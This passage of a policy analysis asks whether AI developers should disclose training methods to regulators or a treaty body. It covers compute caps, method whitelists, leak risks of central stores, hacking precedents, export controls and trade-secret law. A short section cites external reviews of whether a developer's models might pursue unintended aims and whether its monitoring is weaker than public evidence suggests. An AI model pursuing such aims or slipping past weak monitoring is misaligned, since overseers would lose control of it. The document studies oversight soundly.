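ARI's reports would therefore track one possible cause of algorithmic progress without measuring the progress itself. It would help if developers also reported how much compute they would now need to match their best model of a year ago. If Northlight's model took 10²⁵ FLOP then and would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ now, the company could report a fourfold efficiency gain without saying how it achieved it. The government would have to trust the number or check Northlight's records. ARI would require companies to keep internal records and let the government examine them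 if a filing raised concerns, so officials might see some methods anyway.

Most of this information would stay secret. ARI would protect trade secrets from public records requests and require public summaries only for the part of the filings about safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would also publish combined figures for the industry.

### What evaluators may publish

Testing has its own disputes over secrecy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. A month earlier, both companies had said that evaluators should have editorial independence. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. The talks covered having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company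 from working at another at the same time.

One of Reuters' sources said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The companies' positions may have softened since. Stan reports that Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes secret details but lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

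Details withheld from the public can change an evaluator's mind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked from the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, though it could have.

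This is good evidence that a regulator should be able to read confidential material, but weaker evidence that developers should declare their methods, because the examples affected METR's view of monitoring and not its view of architecture or algorithms.

METR's November assessment comes closer to the disputed secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Algorithmic secrets would fit that description, but outsiders cannot know how many the redacted material contained.

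Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written by reviewers who had seen the private version, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

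Some redactions hide nothing important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers of such a statement know when they are relying on an evaluator's word, but they still cannot check the evidence themselves.

An evaluator also has less power than a regulator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators access like that of employees and said they would help assess how the company trains its models. They could learn a great deal about its methods without any formal declaration. But unless a law gave a regulator its own right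 to ask, the regulator would learn only what Anthropic allowed the evaluators to pass on.

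## Why would an international limit on training need to know the methods?

A national regulator that misjudges a model can often test it again or change the threshold. An international moratorium leaves less room for error, because it is meant to stop anyone from building a more capable model. Each country will hold back only while it believes its rivals are doing the same. If the treaty sets a fixed limit on training compute, developers can use better methods to build more capable models without exceeding it.

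In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers still know a method after governments switch off the chips.

Under a moratorium, methods can also be evidence of a violation. If the treaty bans research into better training, an unfamiliar technique in a permitted run suggests that someone has broken the ban. An ordinary regulator has no research ban to enforce, so it would not use the information this way.

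The problem gets worse the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the supply of computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheats in secret can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves its rivals less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Better methods would presumably also shorten the time rivals have to respond.

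### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets different limits for new models and for models that already exist when it takes effect.

| Training compute | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Inspection, approved methods only | Inspection, approved methods only |
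| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspection, approved methods only | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The limit on existing models is stricter because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many of these models were public, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop large modifications. Northlight, the invented developer, used about 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Under this limit, it could still put an existing model through nearly a tenth of that training without telling anyone.

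*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four specify compute thresholds. Their bans start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the lowest threshold and is the only one to ban further training above a stated amount.

The draft also requires any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore carry out small runs but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

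The last part of the scheme would restrict research that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. An office of the treaty body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

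### One training run under the treaty

Suppose Northlight wants to train a model with 10 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens of medical text and scans. The run would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, so it would need approval.

Northlight's government would first report the run to the treaty body, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The American and Chinese inspectors would check the code against the whitelist of approved techniques, and either side could demand changes. The body would also agree in advance on small changes Northlight could make during training. The body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

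The draft defines methods broadly, including architecture, training algorithms, and ways to divide text into tokens, select or generate data, and split work between chips. It excludes prompting because prompting does not change a model's parameters.

The treaty body could create training exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe. Some exempt runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and smaller ones could be presumed approved. The whitelist would still apply to exempt runs.

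Checking methods would do little to confirm that Northlight was keeping to its stated purpose, since it could train a medical model and a general chatbot with almost the same code. The data and the finished model's abilities would differ much more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that, to keep models from automating AI research, a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check both conditions without learning the architecture, although Scher warns that nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

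### Who would see the code

Under the draft, the treaty body's staff could read the code and data at the training facility or through a secure system the body had approved. The draft would require logging their access, supervising them, keeping data on site, and safeguarding against copying.

Other articles undermine these protections. Article X requires the treaty body to take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Under Article XIII, countries will not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If the body obtained a copy of Northlight's half-trained model, Article X would apparently require it to pass the copy on, even though Article XIII suggests that it should not. The drafters would need to settle this before any developer could judge the risk.

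The arrangement is also unequal, because a French developer would have to open its code to American and Chinese inspectors, but France would have no equivalent right to inspect American or Chinese code. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider the risk worth taking because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Governments that consider the danger smaller may not accept that risk.

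The proposal's own plan for reaching the treaty starts more cautiously. In an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms. The two countries would also notify each other of major training runs in advance. They could therefore build some trust before either had to reveal a method.

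### Declarations that nobody reads

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers declare even more than the draft treaty would require. Organisations that use large computing clusters would report model weights, training data, training code, and the inputs and outputs of models in use. Code here mainly means architectures, optimisation algorithms and the settings chosen for training. The paper acknowledges that these declarations would contain AI companies' core intellectual property.

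A developer's methods would be protected because no foreign official would have to read them. The developer would enter its declaration into a secured computer system that both sides had checked, and the system would release only a small amount of information, such as whether the training run complied with a rule. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology this would need.

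Baker and colleagues propose a way to check rules, but governments would still have to write them. A limit on the number of operations is easy to write as a software test, but a rule against using important new methods is much harder to write that way. The proposal allows people or AI agents to question the declared material through the secured system, but Baker and colleagues say that human testers would make confidentiality harder to protect. A treaty that relied on experts to judge novelty would therefore lose some of the confidentiality that makes the approach attractive.

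The two proposals also apply to different training runs. Baker and colleagues cover only computation on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Even 1,000 H100s running for two months at 40% of their peak speed would do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in the draft treaty. Almost every run that Scher and colleagues would permit is therefore too small for Baker and colleagues' scheme to cover. Governments could lower that scheme's threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more computers.

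### Could small runs produce new methods?

A cap on compute would also stop algorithmic progress if inventing a better method always took a huge training run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether it does by adding up the compute used in the original paper's experiments for each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3.

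The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The experiments behind DeepSeek's adjustable bonus for balancing its experts took 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do as much computation as the transformer experiments in under an hour, and as much as the DeepSeek experiments in about two days.

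Of the 36 innovations, 24 took less than 10²² FLOP in total, including nine that took a negligible amount. All 36 took less than 10²⁴. Some of the other twelve might also have escaped inspection, because the treaty's thresholds apply to single runs, while Barnett's totals cover whole sets of experiments.

The limit on chips would have covered a few more innovations. Barnett found hardware figures for 23, and eight used more computing power than 16 H100s provide. All eight made large training runs more efficient, mostly by dividing work between chips. They produce the same mathematical result, so they do little to weaken a cap on operations, though they could help a group training in secret finish sooner.

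Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of the innovations studied. This estimate leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which could have used far more compute. It also excludes innovations that closed developers kept secret and everything after pretraining. But researchers under a cap would probably use compute more carefully.

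Innovation may be requiring more compute over time. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the treaty's limits would then block many more experiments than Barnett's historical list suggests.

Finding an idea is also easier than proving that it works in a large model. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail at scale. A secret group with 16 chips might find a promising method, but it would want a much larger cluster to confirm it and train a powerful model. Under the treaty, the large clusters would have inspectors. This is the best argument for checking methods, because inspectors can't stop people from having ideas but could stop them from using those ideas at scale. It fails if the group has a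 large secret data centre, as Scher acknowledges.

A legal ban would also discourage people from trying. Scher informally estimates that frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative.

### Can a whitelist recognise something new?

Inspectors with a whitelist can treat any technique that doesn't match an approved entry as new, whether or not it is an improvement, so they don't have to predict what someone might invent. The hard part is deciding how precise the entries should be.

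A whitelist entry that listed only "mixture of experts" would allow Northlight's new gating rule, while one that specified an exact gating function would require Northlight to get permission for every harmless adjustment. Even a precise entry could omit an important detail. One innovation on Barnett's list helps models handle long texts by raising a single number in an established method of marking token positions. A whitelist that approved the method without limiting that number would have allowed the innovation.

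Data is even harder to regulate, because a better mixture of documents can save compute without any new code. Scher accepts that a treaty would have trouble defining an improvement in data. Rules could limit the amount of AI-generated text, which models may write it, or which subjects it covers.

Methods kept secret since before the treaty raise another problem. Northlight already had its gating rule but had never published it, so an inspector who found it in the code could not tell whether Northlight had invented it before or after the ban. A cryptographically signed record of a company's code, one of the measures Scher considers, could establish the date if Northlight had started the record early enough, but not whether Northlight would be allowed to use the rule.

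The simplest workable whitelist would probably contain complete training recipes that developers had already published, with a permitted range for each setting. Northlight would have to leave out its gating rule and train less efficiently, but that loss of efficiency is acceptable under a treaty meant to hold capabilities down. The whitelist would also greatly reduce the danger of leaks, because a developer using a public recipe would have few algorithmic secrets in its code. Inspectors would still have to read the code to confirm that it followed the recipe, and Northlight's medical data would still need protection.

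### The honest developer's problem

Suppose an engineer working on Northlight's medical model accidentally discovers a change that halves the compute needed to train almost any language model. Article IX of the draft would have each country set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries, and the reports would go to the treaty body's research office.

The same article requires penalties for restricted research and does not guarantee immunity to people who report an accidental discovery. Even if the engineer went unpunished, Northlight would probably lose the right to use the discovery, and the American and Chinese governments would both receive a description of it. If the engineer kept quiet, Northlight could use the change in runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody inspects, so the rule would tend to reward concealment.

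The draft gives detailed protection to whistleblowers, including asylum. It could similarly protect people who promptly report their own discoveries, who would need immunity and perhaps a reward. The commentary says that incentives could complement penalties, and mentions a centre that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

Scher also considers having organisations register their research plans before they begin. An approved plan would help an honest developer show that a breach was accidental, and would make it harder for a dishonest one to claim ignorance. But reviewers would often approve projects that later turned out to matter, because nobody can reliably predict what research will find.

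### What the lists would teach

A whitelist of published recipes would reveal almost nothing to rivals, but if developers could add their own unpublished methods, each addition would show other developers a technique that someone thought worth getting approved. Either the United States or China could veto an addition, so both would presumably want to understand it first.

A detailed list of forbidden methods would be more dangerous, because a secret laboratory could use it as a research plan. The treaty restricts research that sharply improves capability or cuts the compute needed, so listing a particular gating rule would in effect officially confirm that it works. Broad categories such as "more efficient training of general-purpose models" reveal much less, but leave researchers unsure what is legal.

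The research office would be expected to answer questions about where the boundary lies, and its answers could leak information too. A developer might describe ten vague ideas and learn which one worried the office most. The office could reduce this risk by answering privately and giving no reasons, but that would make the rules harder for honest researchers to follow.

### Managing without the methods

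The treaty body could instead monitor what permitted models can do. Article XIII lets it test them and use the results when it reviews the thresholds. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP became much more capable, the body could lower the cap without knowing why they had improved. Scher treats an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate, because current tests are too unreliable to prove a violation. Testing would also reveal the gain only after somebody had trained the more capable model.

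The choice depends largely on how long the restraint has to last. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently keep a given capability out of reach, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced models while societies prepare defences. That goal requires less control over methods.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. As methods improved, the cap would eventually have to fall to a level that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach in a week. Compute records, tests and a falling cap might be enough for a pause of a year or two, but a much longer one would need either some control over methods or monitoring of ever smaller computers.

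## What could go wrong if one body held many developers' methods?

A treaty body that approves training methods has to read them first, and it would probably keep a record of what it approved. A national regulator that asks every large developer about unusual techniques would build a similar collection. A thief who now has to break into five companies could then find the same information in one office. The harm would depend on what the thief could do with a method and how soon rivals would have worked it out anyway.

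### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

The 8-bit weights DeepSeek released for V3 take up about 690 gigabytes. If a company limited the data leaving its network to one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about 29 days to copy them, and security staff would have a good chance of noticing. At that rate, a one-page description of a gating rule would take about a hundredth of a second to copy. An employee could also memorise it.

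The most detailed study of the problem is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on published research and on 20 experts in AI and security. The team points out that a company can keep its weights on a few servers, whereas its methods are also in code on researchers' computers, in design documents, in messages and in people's heads. The team found no strong connection between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at its workshop said someone could give away an idea as important as the attention mechanism in transformers during a phone call or a chat at a party.

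Some secrets are too big to memorise, such as a complete training pipeline, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. For Northlight, the invented developer, a limit on data transfer would not protect the new gating rule, but it would help to protect the 400,000 reinforcement learning tasks and the code that grades them. The list of settings that failed might fit on a page, but it could save a rival months of experiments.

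Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a method. Most also apply to model weights, but six are specific to methods or much more serious for them. These include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher into talking about work, and approaching former employees. The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. They worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much by accident.

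A thief who steals weights needs only enough chips to run the model, whereas one who steals a method still has to train a model, which takes compute, data and skilled engineers. But they can apply the method to every model they train afterwards, so it may be worth more than any single model. A thief without the compute could sell the method to someone who has it.

### What a method is worth

According to Slashdot, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some "$100 million secrets" are only a few lines of code. He was asking the US government to help protect AI companies, so he had a reason to emphasise the secrets' value, but the figure is plausible. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million. A method that halved the compute needed would save about $35 million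 on each such run, or $105 million over three.

The same method would save only $50,000 for a group that could afford a $100,000 run. A secret is therefore worth the most to organisations that already have a lot of compute. In a leak, Northlight would lose some of its advantage over competitors, but it would keep the saving because it could go on using its own method.

Researchers have paid less attention to protecting methods than to protecting weights. The essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) complained that AI companies' security for both was about as good as an ordinary technology start-up's security for its software. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that the security of algorithmic secrets was probably more neglected than the security of weights, and *AI Integrity* (June 2026) still called the field "significantly underdeveloped".

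The RAND study, published the following month, sets out five levels of protection. The lowest two are mostly good practice for any company, such as encrypting disks and removing access when people leave. The third divides information into compartments, so that employees see only the parts they need. The fourth is meant to stop most operations by the leading state intelligence services, comparable to 100 people working for a year with $10 million. It includes isolated networks and strict travel rules, and two people must be present when anyone accesses the most sensitive information. The fifth is meant for operations costing up to $1 billion. It bans remote work on protected methods and stops anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

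Experts disagreed about whether the higher levels of protection are worth the disruption, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects. A regulator would have the same problem, because a central collection of methods is most useful if an official can compare them and notice that one company's is far more efficient. But that official would have to know several companies' secrets, which the strictest level of protection is designed to prevent.

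### An invented example with five firms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Northlight and four other firms each have an independent 10% chance of leaking their methods in any year. A regulator then puts a full copy of all five firms' methods in a central store, which has a 5% chance of leaking everything in any year.

Northlight's methods now stay secret only if neither Northlight nor the store leaks them:

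$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.95) = 0.145$$

Northlight's risk rises from 10% to 14.5%. The chance that all five firms' methods leak in the same year rises far more, from 1 in 100,000 (0.1 to the fifth power) to about 5%, because a single break-in at the store would expose them all.

The regulator could instead keep each firm's methods in a separate system, each with its own independent 5% chance of a leak.

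| Chance in one year | No store | One central store | Five separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northlight's methods leak | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| At least one firm's methods leak | 41% | 44% | 54% |
| All five firms' methods leak | 0.001% | 5% | 0.006% |

Separate stores almost remove the danger of every firm's methods leaking at once, but they make it more likely that at least one firm's methods leak. The average number of firms affected each year is 0.725 under both arrangements, up from 0.5 without any store. A regulator that feared a rival state acquiring the whole industry's knowledge should prefer separate stores, but the central store would be safer if a single leaked method could do most of the damage.

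The 5% figure could be too low, since a store of five firms' secrets is worth more effort to a thief than any one firm's. But a government can use vetted staff and isolated buildings that few companies would pay for, so the figure could also be too high. The store would add only one percentage point to Northlight's risk if its yearly chance of a leak were about 1.1%.

The assumption that the firms' leaks are independent is also doubtful, because AI companies share suppliers. The customers of Mercor, a start-up that provides training data, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the hackers may have obtained details of customers'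 secret AI projects, though nobody had confirmed this.

Meta was concerned enough about the possible leak to pause its work with Mercor. A company spokesman confirmed the pause in a news report collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists data selection criteria, labelling rules and training strategies among the information that might have leaked.

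If the five invented firms shared a supplier with a 2% yearly chance of exposing all their methods, the yearly chance of losing all five firms' methods would be about 2% without the central store and about 7% with it. The store would more than triple the risk, but that is a proportionally much smaller increase than if the risk had started at 1 in 100,000.

The example also assumes that the store holds complete methods. Someone who stole five of the EU's short documentation forms might learn little. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors the training code, so a leak from records kept under the treaty could expose the complete method.

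### Who a leak would harm

The most obvious loser is the developer. If rivals learn Northlight's gating rule, they can offer similar models at a similar price, and Northlight may not recover what it spent on research. Customers might benefit from the competition. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether society gains or loses when methods spread, because the answer depends on the method and what people can do with it.

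Society has more to lose if a method makes a dangerous capability affordable. Suppose a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. A leaked method that cut the compute tenfold would reduce the cost to $700,000. The RAND study raises particular concern about techniques used after pretraining, because a small team could apply them to a public model without paying for a full training run. A thief's lack of compute would therefore be much less of an obstacle to using these techniques.

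A rival state could benefit more from stolen methods than most thieves, because it may already have large data centres and skilled engineers. Better methods would also help a country that has trouble buying advanced chips. The US government has accused China of spying on American AI on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, was convicted of economic espionage and of stealing confidential AI technology for China's benefit, according to an Axios report quoted by Currier (2026). Ding had disputed that the material was secret.

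Under a moratorium, the theft of a method could damage the treaty itself. A state with a stolen method and a hidden data centre would need less compute to build a forbidden model. Other countries might leave the treaty if they even suspected that a state had both. The method's owner might never find out, since a state that keeps a stolen method secret leaves little evidence of the theft.

The government that holds the files could also misuse them. It might give Northlight's gating rule to a military laboratory or a favoured competitor, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could concentrate information and power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could use the system against others.

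Better cybersecurity would not prevent this kind of misuse, because the officials involved would have permission to open the files. Logging who reads the files and storing less information would help. Companies may also have legal remedies, but these remedies cannot undo a competitor's knowledge of a method.

### When hackers targeted official bodies

The closest precedent for a theft of company filings is the 2016 hack of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Public companies submit their reports through the SEC's EDGAR system and can send a test filing first. The hackers took thousands of these test filings, including 157 earnings announcements, some of which companies had not yet published. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that traders used the information to make $4.14 million. The SEC (2019) charged a Ukrainian hacker, six traders and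 two companies.

CyberScoop's *Two Ukrainians charged with hacking into SEC's EDGAR database* puts the trades between May and October 2016, but the SEC did not announce the breach until September 2017. Test filings were only meant to check that a submission would go through, so they did not need to contain real earnings figures. An AI regulator could similarly end up with secrets it never asked for if a developer attached an internal design document to a routine form.

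A government cannot make a stolen training method secret again. The method can stay useful for much longer than stolen earnings figures, which lose their value once the company publishes them. Stolen fingerprints pose a similar problem, because a government cannot replace them as it can a password. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks on government employees, concluded that hackers had taken the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. About 1.1 million of the records included fingerprints, according to the office's statement, quoted by the Homeland Security Digital Library.

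About 1.8 million of those people had never applied for a background check. Most were the spouses or partners of applicants. A developer's declaration could expose outsiders in the same way, for example by describing how another company's model was used as a teacher model.

A state may spy on an international body that it has agreed to support. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Dutch government said that their car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Russia is a member of the organisation, which had been analysing the poison used in an attack in England that Britain blamed on Russia. The operation failed, but an AI treaty body that held American and Chinese methods would similarly tempt both countries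 to spy on it.

Hackers have also broken into official bodies in 2026. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which serves US state insurance regulators, discovered a theft on 11 June. The hackers used a flaw in Oracle software that they had begun exploiting in May, two weeks before Oracle released an emergency fix. According to SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026), the association said the stolen data included insurers' public financial reports and credit ratings of their investments. The hackers claimed to have personal information too, which the association denied. If hackers stole data from a body that held AI developers' methods, each developer would have to wait for investigators to work out which of its documents, if any, had been taken.

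The European Commission matters more here, because its AI Office can demand developers' documentation. The Commission disclosed three cyber incidents in 2026. The best documented began on 19 March, when hackers used a compromised security scanner, Trivy, to obtain a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. The Commission's security team received its first alerts five days later. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the extortion group ShinyHunters later published 340 gigabytes of the stolen data, which came from websites hosted for up to 71 Commission departments and other EU bodies. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

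A government store is not automatically safer than a private one. Aqua Security attributes the Trivy compromise to TeamPCP, and The Next Web reports that the same group planted the malicious LiteLLM code that reached Mercor. The group's code therefore exposed both the Commission and Mercor, a supplier to companies the Commission regulates, within days of each other, through software that thousands of organisations use.

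In October another attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The Commission detected it on 22 October but confirmed it publicly only on 19 November, after press reports. A spokesman said then that there was no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly. Five days later, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, a Commission website.

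None of these reports mentions documents about AI models. The incidents do not show that the AI Office would lose a developer's source code, because websites and payroll systems usually have weaker protection than a regulator's most sensitive files. Still, they are a good reason to keep those files on a separate network and to request them only when officials have a use for them.

### Would the secrets get out anyway?

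Supporters of declaration can reply that AI companies already lose secrets in many ways. Researchers take their knowledge to new employers, and companies publish papers. Open-weight releases reveal a model's architecture and may let outsiders infer some of the methods behind it.

Rivals can also learn from a closed model without seeing its methods. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba used fake accounts to extract Claude's capabilities and train competing models at a fraction of the cost, a practice known as distillation. Toner (2026) argued in testimony to the US Senate that other factors matter at least as much in explaining how Chinese companies can follow American ones so quickly, including break-ins, disloyal employees and the real inventiveness of Chinese researchers.

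Sometimes a rival only needs to know that an idea works. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe, and DeepSeek matched it with R1 four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. If Northlight's secrets last only four months, a leak from the regulator after a year does no harm.

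Broader comparisons also suggest a lead of months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed model available to the public in December 2026.

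These figures measure how long it takes to match a model's overall performance, not how long a particular method stays secret. A rival could catch up with more compute or a different technique and never discover Northlight's gating rule. Some of the leading companies' best models are also unreleased, so their real lead may be longer. The RAND study says some methods give a company an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

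The reply is strongest when companies' own security is poor. If Northlight already had a 50% yearly chance of a leak, the hypothetical central store would raise it to only 52.5%. But declaration adds more risk as companies' security improves. If Northlight cut its own risk to 1%, the store would raise it to about 6%, and most of the remaining risk would come from the regulator.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" (2025)* offers another reason for optimism. Software companies long argued that openness about their technology would discourage innovation, but the security industry became more transparent and does not appear to have suffered badly. The comparison is only partly convincing, because publishing a flaw in a program helps its owner and users fix it, while publishing an efficient training method mostly helps other people train models.

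If secrets usually lose their value quickly, a regulator could wait before collecting them. It might ask Northlight for a general description now and the full gating rule in a year, when a leak would probably do much less harm. A year's delay may be tolerable for updating a compute threshold, but inspectors deciding whether to approve a training run under a moratorium would need the method before the run began.

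### Could a filing count as an export?

A developer might also break its own country's law by declaring a method abroad. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but would not cover foreigners' use of the model through a website or app. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

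Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

DeepSeek could probably declare V3's architecture to the European Commission without difficulty, because it has published the details. Declaring an unpublished training method on the final list would be harder. China's 2001 regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer out of the country through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. A compulsory filing with a regulator does not clearly fit any of these. But China's Export Control Law of 2020 also applies when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign organisation, which fits such a filing fairly well. Whether export rules covered the filing could therefore depend on which law the Chinese government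 used and how officials interpreted it.

A Chinese developer could face a demand from the European Commission for information that the Chinese government would not let it export. The Commission can fine a company for refusing, but it cannot grant the Chinese export licence the developer would need to comply. The developer might avoid the conflict by publishing the method or leaving the European market, though some people would object to either choice.

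American law could create the same problem. The US Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. They generally exempt published information. If the government put an unpublished training method on its control list, a developer might need a licence to show the code to a Chinese inspector in California.

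Governments that signed a treaty could exempt declarations and inspections from their export rules. A national regulator acting alone could not change another country's law. It also could not rely on sending its staff to read the code at the developer's office, because both the American regulations and China's 2020 law can apply when a foreigner receives the technology, even if it never crosses a border.

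## Can the law compel disclosure, and does it protect what is disclosed?

Even if no export rule applies, a developer may argue that its methods are its property, which a government must leave alone or pay for. American courts have accepted this argument when a government wanted to publish a secret or use it to help competitors. A regulator that only wants to read a method is in a much stronger legal position, as long as it can keep the method confidential.

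### What counts as a trade secret

Almost any business information can be a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists things that could qualify at an AI company, including architecture, training data, compute, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability could be a trade secret.

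Northlight, the invented developer, could probably claim its new gating rule and its list of failed settings as trade secrets. It could also try to claim the existence of its unreleased teacher model, although that is a single fact rather than a method. It could not claim its context length or the words "mixture of experts", because neither would be much use to a rival. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh explains that companies can more easily claim exact instructions than general descriptions, because general descriptions give less away. A vague answer on the EU's documentation form might therefore contain no trade secrets.

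AI companies rely on trade secrecy partly because patents and copyright suit them badly. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) points out that a new algorithm or architecture may be too abstract to patent, and that model weights lack the human author that copyright requires. A patent would also make the method public. But a trade secret is fragile property. A rival that discovers the gating rule independently may use it freely, and if the rule becomes public, Northlight permanently loses its protection.

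### When disclosure becomes a taking

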